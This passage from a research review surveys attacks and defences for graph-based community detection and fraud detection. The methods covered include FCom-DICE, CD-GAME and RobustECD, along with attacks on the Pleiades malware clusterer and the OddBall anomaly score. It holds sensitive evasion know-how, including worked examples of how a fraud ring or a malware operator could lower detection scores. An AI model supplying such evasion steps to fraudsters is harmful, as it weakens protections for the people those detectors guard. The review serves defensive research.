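Detectors based on graph neural networks also use the nodes' features, so an attacker who changes only the edges leaves part of the detector's input unchanged. In 2020, Li and colleagues made an early attempt to hide chosen individuals from such detectors without access to the detector. Their method trains two networks in turn, one that proposes a changed graph and one that stands in for the unknown detector. The changed graphs also helped hide the individuals from other learned detectors.

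FCom-DICE, introduced in 2026, changes both edges and features. Its main target is DMoN, a graph neural network that assigns nodes to communities by maximising a smooth version of modularity. Most of the tests used artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes with a mean degree of 25 and between 12 and 25 communities. Using artificial graphs made it possible to vary the number of edges leading out of a community separately from how much its features differ from those of other communities. The budget ranged from 1% to 100% of the edges inside the community being hidden, and each test used 50 random graphs.

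The first experiments applied ordinary DICE. Concealment was easiest when half of all edges already connected different communities and the communities' features overlapped, with the crowd score reaching about 0.8. The spread score never exceeded about 0.175, partly because of its formula. In a graph of 12 equal communities, a community of 83 nodes can't score above 1/7, or 0.14, even if the detector scatters it perfectly.

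A regression then related the scores to properties the communities had before any flips. The model's predictions depended mostly on the ratio of outside to inside edges and on the distance between the community's average features and those of other communities.

| Property | Share of importance, spread score | Share of importance, crowd score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of outside to inside edges | 49% | 45% |
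| Distance in features | 37% | 33% |
| Number of nodes in the community | 2% | 2% |

The model explained 55% of the variation in the spread score and 69% in the crowd score. Community size played a small role, which seems to contradict Fionda and Pirrò, who found small groups easier to hide. The results probably differ because Fionda and Pirrò allowed every group the same few flips, whereas here the budget grew with the number of inside edges, so larger communities received more flips.

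FCom-DICE deletes random inside edges, as DICE does, but chooses outside edges by features. For a random member, it finds the outside community with the most similar average features and adds an edge to a node there. It then replaces the member's own features with that community's average. (The printed algorithm selects the largest squared distance, which would be the least similar community, but the accompanying description makes the intention clear.)

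FCom-DICE improved most on DICE for communities with only 1% of their edges leading outside. For some levels of feature separation, its spread score was more than 2,000% higher than DICE's and its crowd score more than 500% higher. These percentages are large because DICE's scores were close to zero for such communities. Where edges and features were already mixed, the gains shrank to about 8% and 2%. FCom-DICE came close to its best results with 20% to 30% of the maximum budget.

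The feature changes don't count towards the budget, so FCom-DICE can make more changes than DICE under the same nominal limit. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of better-placed edges from that of rewritten features. A group of people might be able to edit their profiles, but they can't easily rewrite features that someone else records, such as the time and amount of a payment.

Results were similar but less regular on three real networks: 2,405 Wikipedia pages, 4,039 Facebook users and 7,880 Bitcoin transactions. The consensus of 50 Louvain runs defined the communities. With artificial features, the gains were largest on Wikipedia and smallest on Facebook, but the gain in the spread score on Facebook was considerably larger with its original features.

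Two other neural detectors, DiffPool and MinCut, gave less stable results, often putting nearly all nodes into one or a few huge communities even without an attack. On Facebook, this gave the unimproved method a crowd score close to 1 and a spread score close to 0, leaving FCom-DICE little room to improve. When a detector fails in this way, a group gets a high concealment score even if nobody has hidden it.

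The FCom-DICE experiments also checked more properties of the changed graph than the other studies did. With budgets of up to 15%, the degree distribution always met a strict similarity standard used in earlier work on attacks. Above 15%, some large, well-separated communities failed this check, and the strongest concealment needed budgets of 20% to 30%. The overall community structure hardly changed with the budget. Changes to the features were easier to detect. When communities had very distinct features, a statistical test detected the changes in about half of the graphs after the method had rewritten the features of only 21 to 30 of the 1,000 nodes. The test found nothing when features overlapped strongly, but rewriting them then brought little benefit.

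### Hiding a single member

*Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search* (Bernini, Silvestri and Tolomei, KDD 2024) studies how one person can hide their membership in a community without disguising the rest of the group. An attempt succeeds if the person's old and new communities, excluding that person, overlap by less than a chosen threshold. A program trained through trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, decides which of the person's edges to delete inside the community and which to add outside it. In the paper's tests, the program struck a better balance between success and disruption to the network than simpler methods.

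Moving a single node to another community should take far fewer edge flips than hiding a group. If a node has six edges, all inside its community, it needs about seven flips before Louvain would move it to another community of similar size. These can be any mix of deleting edges inside its community and adding edges outside it, as long as all the added edges go to that one other community. DICE adds edges at random, so they scatter over many communities and are less efficient. This may help explain why deletions worked better than additions for DICE against DMoN, whereas Waniek and colleagues found that the balance between the two hardly mattered.

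A leader may instead want to look unimportant. Waniek and colleagues tested a method for this, called ROAM. It cuts the leader's tie to a well-connected contact, then connects that contact to several of the leader's other contacts so the leader can still reach the contact indirectly. Running ROAM and DICE together had little effect on how well the group hid. The leader's influence, measured by simulating how information spreads, fell substantially in some networks and rose in others. On directed networks, the combination sometimes made the leader more central.

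### Which detectors resist best

The studies agree only in part, and few of them tested the same detectors. Infomap has the best record of resisting attacks, but the evidence comes mainly from Waniek and colleagues' undirected networks. Fang and colleagues didn't test it, and Fionda and Pirrò tested it but didn't single it out as especially resistant. Label propagation did worst in Fang and colleagues' experiments and was one of the two detectors that a single flip was enough to mislead on the power grid, although its randomness may exaggerate the effect in both cases.

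No modularity-maximising method is clearly the most robust. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the greedy method lost slightly less than Louvain on the two smallest networks and slightly more on the third. None of these three studies tested Leiden, which guarantees connected communities. That guarantee might make some deletions inside communities more effective.

Resistance to attack also matters little if a detector performs poorly on a clean graph. DMoN was harder to deceive than DiffPool and MinCut mainly in the sense that it found meaningful communities in the first place. A useful ranking of detectors would report how well each one recovers known groups both on a clean graph and after an attack.

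### Small graphs and well-informed groups

The largest network in Fang and colleagues' experiments has 379 nodes, and many of Waniek and colleagues' networks are smaller. Four flips are 5% of the karate club's edges. They would be a negligible share of the edges in a graph of Polymarket's size, though they could still matter to a small group with few edges. The number of flips a group needs depends mostly on how many edges it has inside and outside the group, so small graphs may be a reasonable guide for groups of similar size. They are a poor guide to attacks on the whole partition, which need a budget that grows with the graph and a search that runs the detector thousands of times.

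Most of the experiments also begin with a community that the detector returned. Waniek and colleagues, and Fionda and Pirrò, call this the worst case because the group is fully exposed. Hiding such a group may also be easier than it looks, because the detector might not have returned the same community on the next run even if the graph had not changed. Real groups, such as a fraud ring or the members of a political organisation, rarely match a detected community exactly, and the detector may already place some of their members in other communities.

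The methods require different amounts of knowledge. DICE, safeness and Nagaraja's local edge addition require little beyond the group's own membership and edges. Fionda and Pirrò's modularity algorithm requires the partition, and FCom-DICE also requires the average features of every community. Q-Attack and the degree-preserving attack require the entire graph and a copy of the detector. An operator who wants to protect a network before publishing it has all of this, but a few users acting on their own normally don't, so the results for the first three methods are the most relevant to them.

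## Benchmark experiments with defences

The owner of a graph can clean it before the algorithm runs, train the embedding differently, or choose a detector that is harder to mislead. Most tests of such defences compute the edge flips to attack the undefended method, then add the defence. This makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker who learns of it can choose other flips. A defence can also do harm when there is no attack, for example by deleting genuine edges.

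### Removing suspicious edges

Low-rank reconstruction relies on attacks mostly adding structure outside a graph's few strongest patterns. The owner rebuilds the adjacency matrix from only its largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. On the two triangles joined by the bridge 3–4, rebuilding from the two largest eigenvalues gives the edges inside the triangles values of 0.64 to 0.68 and the bridge 0.42. A cutoff of 0.5 would delete the bridge, although it is a genuine edge.

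If an attacker adds the edge 1–6, the false edge and the bridge both get 0.36. No method that uses only the edges could tell them apart, because swapping node 1 with node 3 and node 6 with node 4 exchanges the two edges and leaves the altered graph unchanged. The owner would need other information, such as node features or an earlier copy of the graph.

*REGE* (Shafi, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2024) uses reconstruction to measure uncertainty about edges instead of deleting them. It rebuilds the graph many times, with more eigenvectors each time, and averages the results into a weight $W_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for each pair of nodes. The uncertainty of a pair is $1 - |2W_{ij} - 1|$, which is highest at a weight of 0.5. Training begins with the simplest reconstruction and adds more noise to nodes whose edges are uncertain. On Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs, under attacks that changed 1% or 10%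 of the graph, accuracy was on average 1.5% higher than with competing defences, including GCN-SVD, which trains directly on a low-rank reconstruction.

These models are classifiers trained with labels. In one of the three attacks, Metattack, the flips were chosen using an ordinary GCN, so the attack was not adapted to the defence. It is unclear whether low-rank cleaning would help DeepWalk, which already compresses the graph to a few numbers per node and still loses accuracy under attack.

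Spectral clustering groups nodes by their entries in the leading eigenvectors. In 2017, Bojchevski and co-authors proposed a version that models false edges as a sparse corruption of a clean graph. According to *Robust spectral clustering with rank statistics* (2024), comparatively few works on spectral clustering consider robustness.

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise false edges. Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Pinar (2018) tried this at Sandia National Laboratories in *An Example of Counter-Adversarial Community Detection Analysis*, using 208 web pages related to ham radio and the 594 links between them. Pages that interest an analyst more are labelled "hot", and those that interest the analyst less are labelled "cold". The analyst inspects the Louvain communities with the highest average temperature. A site that wants to avoid attention can add links from its own page to any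 other. For one site, adding about 20 links lowered its community's average temperature from about 0.4 to −0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The defenders generated 100 artificial graphs with similar statistics, attacked each with 20 false links, and trained decision trees to separate the false links from the original ones. The trees used features such as the number of triangles containing a link and how often Louvain put its two ends in the same community. The defenders then deleted every link in the attacked real graph that the trees classified as false. This worked reasonably well when they had trained on attacks from the right site, but generally failed, with one exception, when they had guessed the wrong site. Kegelmeyer and colleagues remark that a defender who can guess the attacking site may not need much of the remaining analysis.

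The attacker in this test knows the data and the analyst's method, but its listed capabilities do not include knowledge of the trees. Genuine links outnumber false ones by about 30 to 1, so if the trees wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine links, the owner would delete about 30 of them to remove at most 20 false ones.

### Adding predicted edges

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *RobustECD*, mainly repaired graphs by adding edges. Their faster method, RobustECD-SE, works as follows:

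1. Score every pair of nodes without an edge by eight measures of similarity, most of them based on common neighbours.
2. For each measure, make ten copies of the graph and add random edges to each, favouring pairs with high scores.
3. Run the detector on all 80 copies and count how often each pair of nodes shares a community.
4. Link the nodes that share a community often enough, treat the large connected pieces as communities, and assign each leftover node to the one it most resembles.

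The slower method, RobustECD-GA, uses a genetic algorithm to search for changes that raise modularity, mainly additions inside communities and deletions between them.

Zhou and colleagues tested both on four small networks with known communities. They computed the flips against plain Louvain, except on the football network, where they targeted Walktrap, another detector. The table gives Louvain's NMI with the true communities.

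| Network | Clean | Attacked | Clean, with RobustECD-SE | Attacked, with RobustECD-SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 0.587 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.484 |
| Political books | 0.512 | 0.343 | 0.560 | 0.564 |
| Football | 0.890 | 0.755 | 0.906 | 0.886 |
| PolBlogs | 0.376 | 0.336 | 0.551 | 0.493 |

On political books and PolBlogs, Louvain did better on the attacked graph with the repair than on the clean graph without it. Much of this gain is unrelated to the attack, because the repair also improves results on clean graphs. A fairer measure of resistance is how much the attack lowers the score when both the clean and attacked graphs are repaired. By this measure, the attack did not lower the score on political books, and on football the drop was only 0.020, compared with 0.135 without the repair. On the karate club, however, the attack lowered the score more with the repair (0.516) than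 without it (0.337).

The experiments also included clustering of node2vec vectors, a rare test of a defence on a poisoned random-walk embedding. RobustECD-SE raised the NMI on all four attacked networks, from 0.462 to 0.643 on political books but only from 0.434 to 0.469 on PolBlogs. RobustECD-GA lowered the NMI on PolBlogs to 0.377.

Flips computed against Louvain also severely degraded the results of Infomap, the detector that DICE had harmed least on undirected networks. On the karate club, Infomap's NMI fell from 0.699 to 0, and RobustECD-SE raised it only to 0.425.

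Adding edges can hurt a clean graph whose communities are already distinct. Neither of the two triangles is missing an edge, so a rule based on common neighbours can only add edges between them, such as 1–4. On the football network, results got steadily worse as RobustECD-SE added more edges. For node2vec, the NMI on the clean football network dropped from 0.912 to 0.898.

An attacker who knows about the repair might exploit it. Adding edge 1–6 to the two triangles raises the number of unconnected pairs with a common neighbour from four to six, all of them between the groups, so the repair could increase the damage. Zhou and colleagues did not compute attacks against the repaired detector. Both methods have versions that use the true number of communities, which a real owner seldom knows.

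Running time is another drawback. With Louvain on PolBlogs, RobustECD-SE took 17 seconds and RobustECD-GA took almost four hours. On a co-authorship network of 26,183 nodes, RobustECD-SE took an hour and a half.

### Training against worst-case noise

Adversarial training leaves the graph alone and changes how the model learns from it. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Network Embedding*, applied it to DeepWalk. For each batch of training pairs, the method finds the small change to the vectors that would raise the loss most, approximately

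$$n = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a node's vector and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. It then trains the vectors to have a low loss both with and without this change. Closely connected pairs get smaller changes, so that the noise does not push them apart.

Dai and colleagues added noise of size 2 to finished DeepWalk vectors of Cora. Random noise reduced classification performance by 3.35%, while noise in the worst-case direction reduced it by 16.25%. On clean graphs, adversarial training improved classification on average by 5.06% on Cora and 6.45% on Citeseer, and link prediction on five networks by 4.62%, compared with the same version of DeepWalk without it. Training with random noise made little difference.

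These gains were measured on unaltered graphs, so they reflect how well the vectors generalise, not how well they withstand poisoning. Adversarial training applies noise to the vectors, but a false edge adds false pairs to the training data. The training cannot distinguish these pairs from real ones and may fit them more firmly. Even the rule that gives closely connected pairs less noise relies on connections in the poisoned graph.

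A second version of the method restricts the noise to directions towards a node's five nearest neighbours among the vectors, so each change resembles swapping the node for a similar one. This is closer to a change in the graph, but harmful edges often join dissimilar nodes.

### Letting a node belong to several communities

With Louvain or Leiden, a node that joins a new community leaves the old one, but an overlapping detector can keep it in both. *Using Overlapping Methods to Counter Adversaries in Community Detection* (Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) tested whether this helps in the situation the Sandia team studied, where an attacker wants a node to look uninteresting.

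They compared Louvain and Leiden with four detectors that allow communities to overlap. Clique percolation joins cliques that share all but one node. Hierarchical link clustering (HLC) groups similar edges instead of grouping nodes, and a node belongs to every community that contains one of its edges. In HLC, two edges that meet at a node are similar if their other ends have similar neighbours.

In the two triangles, edges 1–2 and 1–3 have a similarity of 0.75, which is the overlap between the neighbourhoods of nodes 2 and 3 (each neighbourhood includes the node itself). Node 1 can add edges to every node in the other triangle without changing this similarity, because the new edges do not alter the neighbourhoods of nodes 2 and 3. In Louvain, the same edges would count directly towards moving node 1.

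The third overlapping method merges groups of triangles, and the fourth, NOCD, trains a graph neural network to predict edges from community memberships. The attacker knew which detector the analyst would use, could add up to 50 edges at the target node, and chose the strongest of several attacks after trying them on that detector. The score is the number of nodes the analyst has to inspect, starting with the hottest communities, to be sure of reaching the target. The table gives the average score over ten targets for the strongest attack on each detector.

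| Graph (nodes) | Louvain | Leiden | Clique percolation | HLC | NOCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football (115) | 105 | 105 | 33 | 29 | 43 |
| Kidnapping group (207) | 188 | 192 | 35 | 51 | 120 |
| Co-authors (379) | 367 | 361 | 52 | 49 | 172 |
| Email (1,005) | 986 | 978 | 774 | 284 | 438 |
| Cora (2,708) | 2,367 | 2,600 | 277 | 426 | 1,233 |
| Citeseer (3,312) | 1,607 | 1,603 | 345 | 404 | 807 |
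| Power grid (4,941) | 3,678 | 4,001 | 448 | 374 | 1,525 |

An analyst using Leiden on Cora would have to inspect 96% of the graph, compared with 10% for clique percolation. Leiden was no more robust than Louvain overall. Leiden guarantees that communities are connected, but this offers little protection against a node that only adds edges.

Bojchevski and Günnemann's embedding attack, limited to adding edges at the target, was the strongest attack for only one of the 42 combinations of graph and detector. Unlike the attacks that usually did best, it does not account for temperature.

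The overlapping methods are still vulnerable. Miller and colleagues also let the attacker connect the target's new neighbours to its old ones. This changes the neighbourhoods that HLC relies on and creates new cliques for clique percolation to join. It usually helped the attacker substantially against both methods. NOCD, which finds fewer and larger communities, was affected less. Even so, an overlapping detector remained the analyst's best choice on every graph.

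Without an attack, Louvain or Leiden did best on four of the seven graphs. HLC finds many small communities, and some are hotter than the target's community. Miller and colleagues calculated that HLC is a better choice than Louvain or Leiden once the probability of an attack exceeds about 6%. That threshold depends on their test setup. They picked targets from groups that Louvain found in each of 20 runs and assigned temperatures at random, with more hot nodes near the target. This may favour Louvain on clean graphs.

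Like a Polymarket wallet, this attacker can only add edges. The defence is meant to find a node disguised as harmless. It does not show that an overlapping detector would return a hidden ring as a single group.

### Smoothing the graph

Niu and colleagues tested an attack called CD-ATTACK and a defence called CD-DEFENSE, first separately and then against each other in a framework called CD-GAME. The attacker has no access to the owner's detector and trains a graph neural network as a surrogate. The surrogate divides the graph into $K$ communities with a low normalised cut,

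$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\frac{\text{edges leaving } c}{d_c},$$

where $d_c$ is the total degree of community $c$. For the two triangles this is 1/7. A further term in the loss discourages the network from spreading nodes evenly over all communities.

CD-ATTACK gives every candidate flip near a target a priority between 0 and 1 and makes the highest-priority flips, up to the budget. The surrogate then computes a probability for each target and community. The attack finds the two targets whose probabilities are most alike and uses the gradient to adjust the priorities so that even these two become less alike. Because it chooses the flips as a set instead of one at a time, it took 1.4 hours on a graph of 89,250 nodes, compared with 84 hours for a version based on reinforcement learning.

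The defence assumes that neighbours usually have similar features and that an attack makes them less similar. It edits the graph to lower the Rayleigh quotient,

$$R = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2},$$

where the upper sum runs over edges and $x_i$ is the value of a feature at node $i$. Engineers call a signal high-frequency if it changes quickly, and here that means a feature that often differs between the two ends of an edge. If nodes 1 to 3 have the value 1 and nodes 4 to 6 the value −1, $R$ is 0.67 for the two triangles and 1.33 after an attacker adds 1–6. Deleting the false edge restores the original value, but deleting the genuine bridge as well lowers $R$ to 0.

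The defence ranks deletions higher when the edge joins dissimilar nodes, and additions higher when the nodes are similar. Adding an edge can never lower $R$, so a defender who wants to restore deleted edges needs another rule.

In the main tests, the attacker made one flip per target and could change only edges in the targets' immediate neighbourhoods. The next table gives the crowd score, which is higher when the targets are better hidden. The third column is for an attacker that ignores the defence, and the fourth is for one that anticipates it.

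| Graph | Clean | Attack, no defence | Attack ignores defence | Attack anticipates defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP co-authors | 34.1% | 44.9% | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| Cora | 53.6% | 64.5% | 55.7% | 61.0% |
| Amazon photo products | 50.8% | 57.6% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Citeseer | 58.3% | 63.7% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Flickr images | 47.4% | 54.2% | 50.2% | 52.7% |
| OGB-arXiv | 44.0% | 56.6% | 47.1% | 52.1% |

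The defence removed between 59% and 88% of the attack's gain when the attacker ignored it. It did better than RobustECD on all six graphs, though the difference was small on OGB-arXiv. Niu and colleagues attribute the advantage over RobustECD-GA to the use of node features. Randomised smoothing did much worse, and the crowd score was slightly higher with it than with no defence on DBLP.

### When the attacker expects the defence

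CD-GAME lets the attacker move first while taking the defender's reply into account. Let $M_a$ and $M_d$ be the two sides' priorities for flips, and $\mathcal{L}_a$ and $\mathcal{L}_d$ the losses they minimise. A change in $M_a$ affects the attacker's loss directly and also through the reply it provokes, so the full derivative is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_a}{dM_a} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_a}{\partial M_a} - \left(\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial M_d\,\partial M_a}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial M_d^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_a}{\partial M_d}.$$

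(The printed version has $M_a$ in the last denominator, evidently by mistake.) The two sides update their priorities in turn until the priorities converge. If the features $x_i$ are fixed, $\mathcal{L}_d$ is linear in the defender's priorities, so the matrix to be inverted is zero. A working program must therefore differ from the formula.

An attacker that anticipated the defence kept 64% to 88% of the gain in crowd score that it would have had with no defence, and 38% to 65% of the gain in spread score. Results for Louvain and Leiden on DBLP were similar. With Louvain, the crowd score was 37.5% on the clean graph and 45.2% after the attack with no defence. With the defence, it was 36.7% when the attacker ignored the defence and 42.3% when the attacker anticipated it.

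A 12-node part of the DBLP network shows how the attacker adapts to the defender. The attacker targets the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the surrogate places in a machine learning community. The basic attack moves him to a bioinformatics community by deleting one edge, to a very similar co-author. The defender readily restores it, because a missing edge between two such similar people looks wrong. An attacker who expects this avoids the most effective flip, since it is also the easiest to reverse, and instead deletes one edge and adds another, choosing pairs that are less alike. The defender then adds an edge somewhere else, and Bengio stays in the wrong community.

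Niu and colleagues proved that the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the attacker moves first and makes the best choice given how the defender will reply. Their abstract calls it a Nash equilibrium, which is a different concept. The proof relies on each side having finitely many sets of flips to choose from. It does not show that the alternating updates find the equilibrium, so an attacker with a better search might do more damage than the table shows.

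The attack could also be made stronger. On DBLP without a defence, letting the attacker change edges up to three steps from a target raised the crowd score from 44.9% to 63.4%. CD-ATTACK does not change the features, but an attacker who did, as FCom-DICE does, could make the new edges look smooth to this defence.

The experiments do not test the defence on a clean graph, so how much it would degrade results there is unknown. With Louvain, the crowd score after the defence was lower than on the original graph, so the defence did more than undo the attack and probably changed some genuine edges too.

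Tests of this kind are rare. Niu and colleagues described the dynamics of attack and defence in community detection as unexplored, apart from the work by Miller and colleagues, in which the attacker and defender choose among existing methods. A comparable test for a random-walk embedding would include the defence in the attacker's bilevel optimization problem. The attacker would then look for the graph that produces the worst vectors after the owner has cleaned it and retrained the embedding.

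## Evidence from fraud and abuse detection

Outside the laboratory, attacks on graphs are most likely in fraud detection. Confirmed fraud cases are few and expensive to label, so detection tends towards methods that need few or no labels. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that fraudsters have an incentive to change the graph and can do so by creating accounts and transactions.

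### How fraud teams use unlabelled graphs

One common graph links accounts that share a payment card, a phone number or a device. A tight cluster suggests that one person or ring controls the accounts. *Financial Fraud Detection using Jump-Attentive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a group of six people in its authors' production system who had similar card and phone details, one of whom was a verified fraudster. Honest people can end up in such clusters too. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) notes that legitimate users sometimes share an IP address or a device with a fraud group.

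Another kind of graph has accounts on one side and the products they review, or the accounts they follow, on the other. Sellers of fake reviews and followers use the same accounts for many customers, which creates an unusually dense block of edges. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on the social network Weibo in which 3 million fake accounts followed only 20 customers.

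A detector can also describe each node's surroundings with a few numbers, either hand-made features or a learned embedding, and give a high anomaly score to nodes that don't fit the general pattern.

### An attack on a deployed malware detector

The study closest to a working system concerns malware. Many kinds of malware find their operator's server by generating a long list of domain names and trying them in turn. The operator registers only a few of the names, so most lookups fail. Pleiades, a commercially deployed detector, builds a graph of computers and the nonexistent names they looked up. Computers with the same infection look up the same names, so these names form clusters. A classifier then uses the spelling of the names in each cluster to match the cluster to a known malware family or identify a new one.

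*Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Monrose and colleagues, 2017) rebuilt a simplified version of the Pleiades detector and attacked it. The data were 12 days of traffic from a telecommunications company, with an average of 262,000 computers and 1.8 million nonexistent domain names a day. The rebuilt detector found 12 new malware families in that traffic. The paper tested attacks on the spectral clustering that Pleiades uses, on Louvain, and on clustering of node2vec vectors.

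All the attackers know the detector's algorithms and settings and can test names on a copy of the classifier, but they differ in how much of the graph they see. The least informed attacker sees only public information and the lookups made by its own infected computers. A better informed one also has data from a university network with 8,782 computers, and the best informed has the defender's entire graph.

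The first attack adds noise. For every malicious name an infected computer looks up, it also looks up a harmless-looking decoy. The decoys have the same neighbours as the malicious names, so both end up in the same clusters, which makes the clusters harder to classify. The table gives the share of clusters that the classifier labelled correctly when the least informed attacker used one decoy per name.

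| Clustering method | Before the attack | After the attack | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 99.6% | 0% | used for the retraining |
| Louvain | 80% | 2% | 98% |
| node2vec | 89% | 0.8% | 98% |

More knowledge did not help the attacker. With spectral clustering, the classifier's median probability for the true malware family fell to 0% when the attacker knew the least and to 10% when the attacker knew the most.

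The malicious names still clustered together, along with their decoys, so the attack did not hide the infected computers from each other's clusters as community hiding does. Only the spelling check failed, which explains why retraining the classifier on noisy clusters worked so well. Retraining also raised false positives, from 0.32% to about 1.6% for one malware family, and it covers only kinds of noise the defender has already seen.

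Most infected computers were already conspicuous before the decoys added extra lookups. About 91% ranked above the 95th percentile of all computers for the number of nonexistent names they looked up, and the decoys raised their average rank by only about 0.1 percentage points. The decoys raised the average rank of the other 9% from the 70th percentile to the 89th. An alarm at the 95th percentile would catch most of the infected computers without using a graph, but it would also flag about 13,000 computers a day.

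### Hiding by sharing less

The second attack makes the infected computers look up fewer names in common. Spectral clustering keeps only the strongest patterns in the graph, so a small or loosely connected group can end up in a huge mixed cluster. Chen and colleagues tried this with 10 infected computers and 618 generated names. Before the attack, each computer had looked up an average of 48% of the names. The operator wants to keep this share high, because shared names make the infected computers easier to control.

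The next table gives the highest density at which the group could still hide, which depends on how many dimensions the defender keeps.

| Defender's method | Highest density that still hides the group | Density lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral, 35 dimensions | 0.61 | none |
| Spectral, 50 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Spectral, 80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Spectral, 100 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Spectral, 200 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
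| Spectral, 300 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| node2vec | 0.065 | 0.415 |

A standard rule sets the number of dimensions at the point where adding more makes little difference, which was 35 here. At that setting, the operator did not have to give up anything to carry out the attack. With 200 dimensions, the operator had to give up 79% of the density. More dimensions did not always help the defender, since 300 gave no better protection than 80.

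An attacker who cannot see the defender's graph has to guess how many connections to cut. With 35 dimensions, about 75% of the attacker's possible settings hid the group, and better settings on the defender's side lowered this to 25%. These rates count every combination of names kept and computers per name equally, including combinations that leave the attacker with almost no working connections, so they overstate the chance of hiding the group without losing too many connections.

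Against node2vec, the attack reliably succeeded only when the operator kept at most 40 names or let a single computer look up each name. In other settings it worked only sometimes, because the walks are random. Shortening the walks from 20 steps to 12 reduced the share of settings where the attack worked from 62% to 51%.

Chen and colleagues did not run this attack on Louvain. They argued that it would demand too much of the attacker, because every infected computer would need its own way of generating names. That is true if the group of infected computers has no edges to the rest of the graph, since merging unconnected groups always lowers modularity. But infected computers can also share failed lookups with healthy ones, and Louvain can then merge a small group with a neighbouring one because of the resolution limit.

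The attack on spectral clustering also succeeded at more settings as the network grew. When Chen and colleagues kept only 10% of the computers, it failed at most settings. Tests on small benchmark graphs may therefore underestimate how easily a small group can hide from an embedding with few dimensions.

### Attacking an anomaly score

OddBall, an unsupervised detector, looks at each node together with its neighbours and counts the nodes $N$ and edges $E$ in this small subgraph. In most networks these follow a regular pattern,

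$$\ln E \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln N,$$

with a slope $\beta_1$ between 1 and 2. OddBall fits this line to the whole graph and gives high scores to nodes far from it. For a node with ten neighbours, $E$ is 10 if none of the neighbours know each other and 55 if all of them do. The first pattern could be a spammer contacting strangers, and the second a ring whose members all deal with each other.

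*BinarizedAttack* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2021) searches for the edge flips that most reduce the scores of chosen nodes. It is a poisoning attack because the flips also shift the fitted line. The method keeps a yes-or-no decision and a continuous value for every possible flip. It computes the scores from the decisions, uses the gradient to adjust the continuous values, and then updates the decisions. An attack that rounded only at the end, as Sun and colleagues' attack on embeddings does, failed in several cases.

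Zhu and colleagues tested five graphs of about 1,000 nodes, including samples from a blogging site, Wikipedia votes and a Bitcoin trading platform. BinarizedAttack reduced the targets' total score by up to 90%. On the three real networks it needed an average of about four to nine flips per target. Two line-fitting methods that give less weight to outliers weakened the attack only slightly.

The attacker in these tests knows the whole graph and can add or delete any edge. Zhu and colleagues imagine someone who tampers with the data while the defender is collecting it, but most fraudsters have far less power than that. OddBall is so simple that a weaker attacker can do well too. Suppose the fitted line is $E = N^{1.5}$ and a fraudster belongs to a ring of 11 accounts that are all connected to each other. The line predicts 36 edges, but there are 55, so the fraudster's score is 4.5. If the fraudster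 adds edges to four strangers who aren't connected to each other or to the rest of the ring, there are 59 edges and the line predicts 58, so the score falls to 0.7. The fraudster only has to know their own ring. The ring would need 44 such edges to protect all 11 members.

Zhu and colleagues drew the targets from the 50 nodes with the highest OddBall scores, rather than from known fraudsters. The experiment therefore measures how far an attacker can lower those scores, but not whether OddBall would have caught real fraud.

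This also affects Zhu and colleagues' transfer tests on two other detectors, GAL and ReFeX. Both need labels, which they created from OddBall's scores, so the detectors were learning to reproduce the judgments the attack was designed to change. With 2% of the edges changed, GAL's total predicted probability of anomaly for the targets fell by about 25% on both graphs, which may not be enough to take a target below the alarm threshold. For ReFeX, the total fell by 33% on the Bitcoin graph and 56% on Wikipedia votes.

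Zhu and colleagues describe the changes as hard to notice, but this depends on the significance level. With the largest budgets, the edge counts of the attacked Bitcoin and Wikipedia graphs differed significantly from the originals in every run at the usual 5% level, but in only one run at the paper's 1% level.

### FRAUDAR and camouflage edges

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector for fake reviews and followers that fraudsters cannot weaken by adding edges to honest products. A camouflage edge of this kind makes a fake account look more like an ordinary customer. FRAUDAR looks for the set $S$ of accounts and products with the highest density

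$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)},$$

where the sum runs over edges inside $S$ and $d_j$ is the number of edges of product $j$. The logarithm gives less weight to reviews of popular products, which attract many honest reviewers.

If 50 fake accounts all review the same 20 products, the block has 1,000 edges. The accounts can add thousands of reviews of other products without changing $g$, because the new edges lie outside the block and do not affect the $d_j$ of the 20 products. If edges were weighted by the number of reviews each account writes, these camouflage reviews would lower the weight of the fraudulent ones and so change $g$.

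The algorithm starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node that contributes least, then returns the densest set it saw along the way. This greedy search always finds a set at least half as dense as the best possible one. Hooi and colleagues used this to bound the fraud. If $\hat g$ is the density of the returned set, no block in the graph can have a density above $2\hat g$. Suppose $m_0$ fake accounts serve $n_0$ customers, and at least a share $\lambda$ of each customer's edges are fake. Each customer then has at most $m_0/\lambda$ edges, which gives each fake edge a minimum weight, so the number of fake edges is at most

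$$2(m_0+n_0)\,\hat g\,\log(m_0/\lambda + 5).$$

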